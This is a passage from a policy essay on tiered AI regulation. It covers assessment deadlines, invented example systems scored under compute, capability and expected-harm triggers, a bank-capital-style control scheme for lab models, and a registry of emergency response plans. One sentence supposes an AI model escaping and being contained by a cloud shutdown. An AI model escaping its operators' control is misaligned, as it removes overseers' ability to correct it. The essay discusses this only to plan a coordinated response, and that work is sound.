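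The assessor has 60 days to finish the assessment. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes a two-step check for AI systems that distinguishes "undetermined" from "no issues", and a law needs the same distinction while an assessment is pending. During that time, a developer can release most systems through its own servers under Level 2 duties, because it can withdraw access later. It can't publish weights or release a model that succeeded on the test of dangerous skills. If the assessor misses the deadline, the regulator must either lift these limits or persuade a court to extend them.

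A developer that disagrees with its level can appeal to an expert panel and then to a court. The duties stay in force during the appeal, since otherwise every developer could postpone them by appealing. People the system might harm can also appeal if they think the level is too low.

The regulator reviews the screen every year. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to allow for replacing a metric as well as changing its value. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends using capability tests to adjust a compute threshold as algorithms improve. The regulator should also assess some systems that the screen didn't select, to learn what the screen misses. If the regulator checked 50 of them at random and found none that belonged in Level 3, the share of unselected systems that belong there could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

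### Three systems under four triggers

Three imaginary systems show how the results differ. All the numbers are invented.

| | Lab-only model | Downloadable cyber model | Patient-ranking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP |
| Users | 2,000 of the developer's staff | Anyone, once the developer publishes the weights | 60 hospitals |
| Completes a simulated network attack | Yes | Yes | No |
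| Expected harm per year | 0.5% chance of a $15 billion disaster = $75 million | 2,000 extra break-ins × $300,000 = $600 million | 150 extra patients harmed × $1 million = $150 million |
| Plausible range | $7.5 million to $750 million | $200 million to $1.8 billion | $100 million to $200 million |

The hospitals use the third model to decide which of 300,000 patients a year should get treatment first. It puts 150 more of them (0.05%) dangerously low on the list than doctors do.

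In this hypothetical example, each single trigger imposes the same three duties: notifying the regulator, passing an outside security test before release, and reporting incidents. The compute trigger fires above 10^25 FLOP, the capability trigger fires when a model completes the simulated attack, and the expected-harm trigger fires above $100 million a year.

| Trigger | Lab-only model | Downloadable cyber model | Patient-ranking model |
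|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Notification and incident reports; no security test unless released | None | None |
| Capability | Notification and incident reports; no security test unless released | Notification, security test and incident reports | None |
| Expected harm | None | Notification, security test and incident reports | Notification, security test and incident reports |
| Two-stage | Level 3: incident reports, outside tests of security and containment, yearly audit, approval for wider use | Level 3: incident reports, outside tests of cyber ability, yearly audit, approval before publishing weights | Level 2: incident reports, outside check of rankings against medical records, yearly audit |

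The expected-harm trigger misses the lab-only model because the model's expected harm of $75 million is below the $100 million threshold. An assessor who put the chance of disaster at 0.7% instead of 0.5% would have estimated $105 million, enough to set off the trigger. It also catches the patient-ranking model but requires a security test, which wouldn't show whether the model puts the wrong patients last.

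Under the two-stage law, the developer of the lab-only model can move to Level 2 by providing better evidence. If an audit of its security narrowed the chance of disaster to between 0.2% and 2%, the upper estimate would fall from $750 million to $300 million.

The comparison makes the two-stage design look better than it is, because the design's screen includes a criterion for each of these systems. The screen would miss a small chatbot that worsened some users' mental illness if the law didn't list companionship as a use. Random checks might find such a chatbot, but possibly only after it had hurt people.

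### A scheme modelled on bank capital

Bank regulators also match requirements to risk. Banks must have a cushion of their owners' money to absorb losses, and riskier loans require a larger cushion. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts this approach to models that AI labs use internally. Three scores determine how tightly a lab must control a model:

- **Effective Compute-at-Risk** multiplies training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how many systems and users it can affect.
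- **Cumulative Red-Team Hours** counts the time experts have spent attacking the model to find weaknesses, with less weight for testers who have limited access or depend on the lab.
- **Alignment Robustness Score** runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Mehta gives the example of an imaginary research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Multiplying that by 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach gives a first score of 3.15 × 10^25. But the lab has disclosed only some of the tools the agent can use, so Mehta uses the top of each factor's range, 0.85 and 0.25. That raises the score to about 6.4 × 10^25, above the 5 × 10^25 at which the strictest tier begins. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the agent, but these count as only 588 after weighting, short of the 1,000 the tier requires. The agent's robustness score is 0.62, below the required 0.75.

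As a result, the agent can't add code to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit is complete. The lab must also restrict the agent's network access, give it no new users or tools, and arrange an independent evaluation. Mehta presents all the thresholds as examples that a pilot would need to calibrate.

The fixed controls are a good model for the second stage of a two-stage law, but the scores don't estimate expected harm. The first score combines a proxy for hazard with a measure of exposure but leaves out vulnerability, and none of the three scores gives the probability or size of a loss. Testing hours also count whether or not the testers find anything. Hours worked by the lab's own staff have a weight of 0.3, so the staff could supply the missing 412 weighted hours by working another 1,373 hours. Mehta proposes giving less credit for testing the same weaknesses again.

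Mehta expects labs to manipulate the scores, as banks have done by choosing favourable assumptions when calculating their own risks. Bank regulators responded with a floor, so a bank's own method can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard method's figure. Mehta would similarly require standard tables for autonomy and reach, with outside audits. The scores also adjust gradually, so labs gain less by timing a release around them. But the controls tighten at once if a model crosses a threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities.

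Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but there is no equivalent for an AI model's capabilities. Central banks can lend money in a financial crisis, but nobody has a comparable way to stop a dangerous model that has already spread. Precise-looking scores could therefore give false assurance. Mehta wants to start with a voluntary pilot and use simulated emergencies to test whether the scheme improves the response.

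### Plans filed before an emergency

Mehta's scheme includes response plans for government-led teams, but companies' own plans also have to fit together. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing failures and leave a gap in how companies and governments would coordinate afterwards. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority describes possible emergencies and collects plans for them. AI labs, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside.

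The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. For example, an AI lab might plan to contain an escaped model by having a cloud company shut down the affected servers within an hour, while the cloud company plans to wait for a court order. They could settle this before an emergency. Mengesha also wants triggers to draw partly on outside measures of harm to society, so that companies don't rely only on technical tests of their models.

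Mengesha suggests that organisations could make their plans credible by posting a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bond would have to be large, since a developer would rather lose $10 million than accept a delay that costs $300 million. Developers could also set their triggers so high that they would almost never have to act. Mengesha would have an independent panel choose the scenarios and auditing rules, and would reward better plans with benefits such as eligibility for government contracts. Some organisations might still file impressive plans that they couldn't carry out, so the registry would need regular drills.

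### Delay, discretion, capture and cost

Sixty days is a long wait for companies that release a new model every few weeks. But developers know their compute budgets in advance, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that a compute threshold can prompt a risk assessment before training starts. Much of the assessment could then be finished by the time the model is ready. Some delay is hard to avoid for developers that want to publish weights, because they can't recall the weights if the model is later found to be dangerous.

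A more serious objection is that the levels give regulators too much discretion. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), which proposes three tiers of duties for technology that infers people's mental states, considers the objection that its tiers are arbitrary and look more precise than they are. It concedes that its thresholds are "provisional legal design, not validated measurements". The same is true of the $10 million and $500 million thresholds above. Fixing the duties for each level beforehand leaves regulators to decide mainly which level applies. A regulator could measure how consistent those decisions are by having a second team assess one system in ten. If the teams often chose different levels, the legislature should use fewer levels or simpler tests.

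Discretion also makes capture easier, since a company can lobby to change its level but not its compute figure. Mehta's remedies include a waiting period before officials can join AI labs, public records of private meetings, and enough technical staff for the regulator to check companies' claims. Mehta also considers the opposite danger, that a government might use safety reports to spy on labs or punish those it dislikes. Limits on how officials can use the data, access to the courts, and a law that expires unless the legislature renews it would reduce this risk.

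The cost to small firms depends mainly on how many systems the screen selects. As with a compute filter, most small firms would avoid the full assessment, but one whose system was selected might be unable to afford it. Mehta suggests grants for some developers and free compliance software. A levy on the largest developers could pay for the assessments, though some small firms would still struggle with the duties that followed. Having a small developer doesn't make the patient-ranking model any safer, and hospitals shouldn't rely on its rankings if the company can't pay to have them checked.
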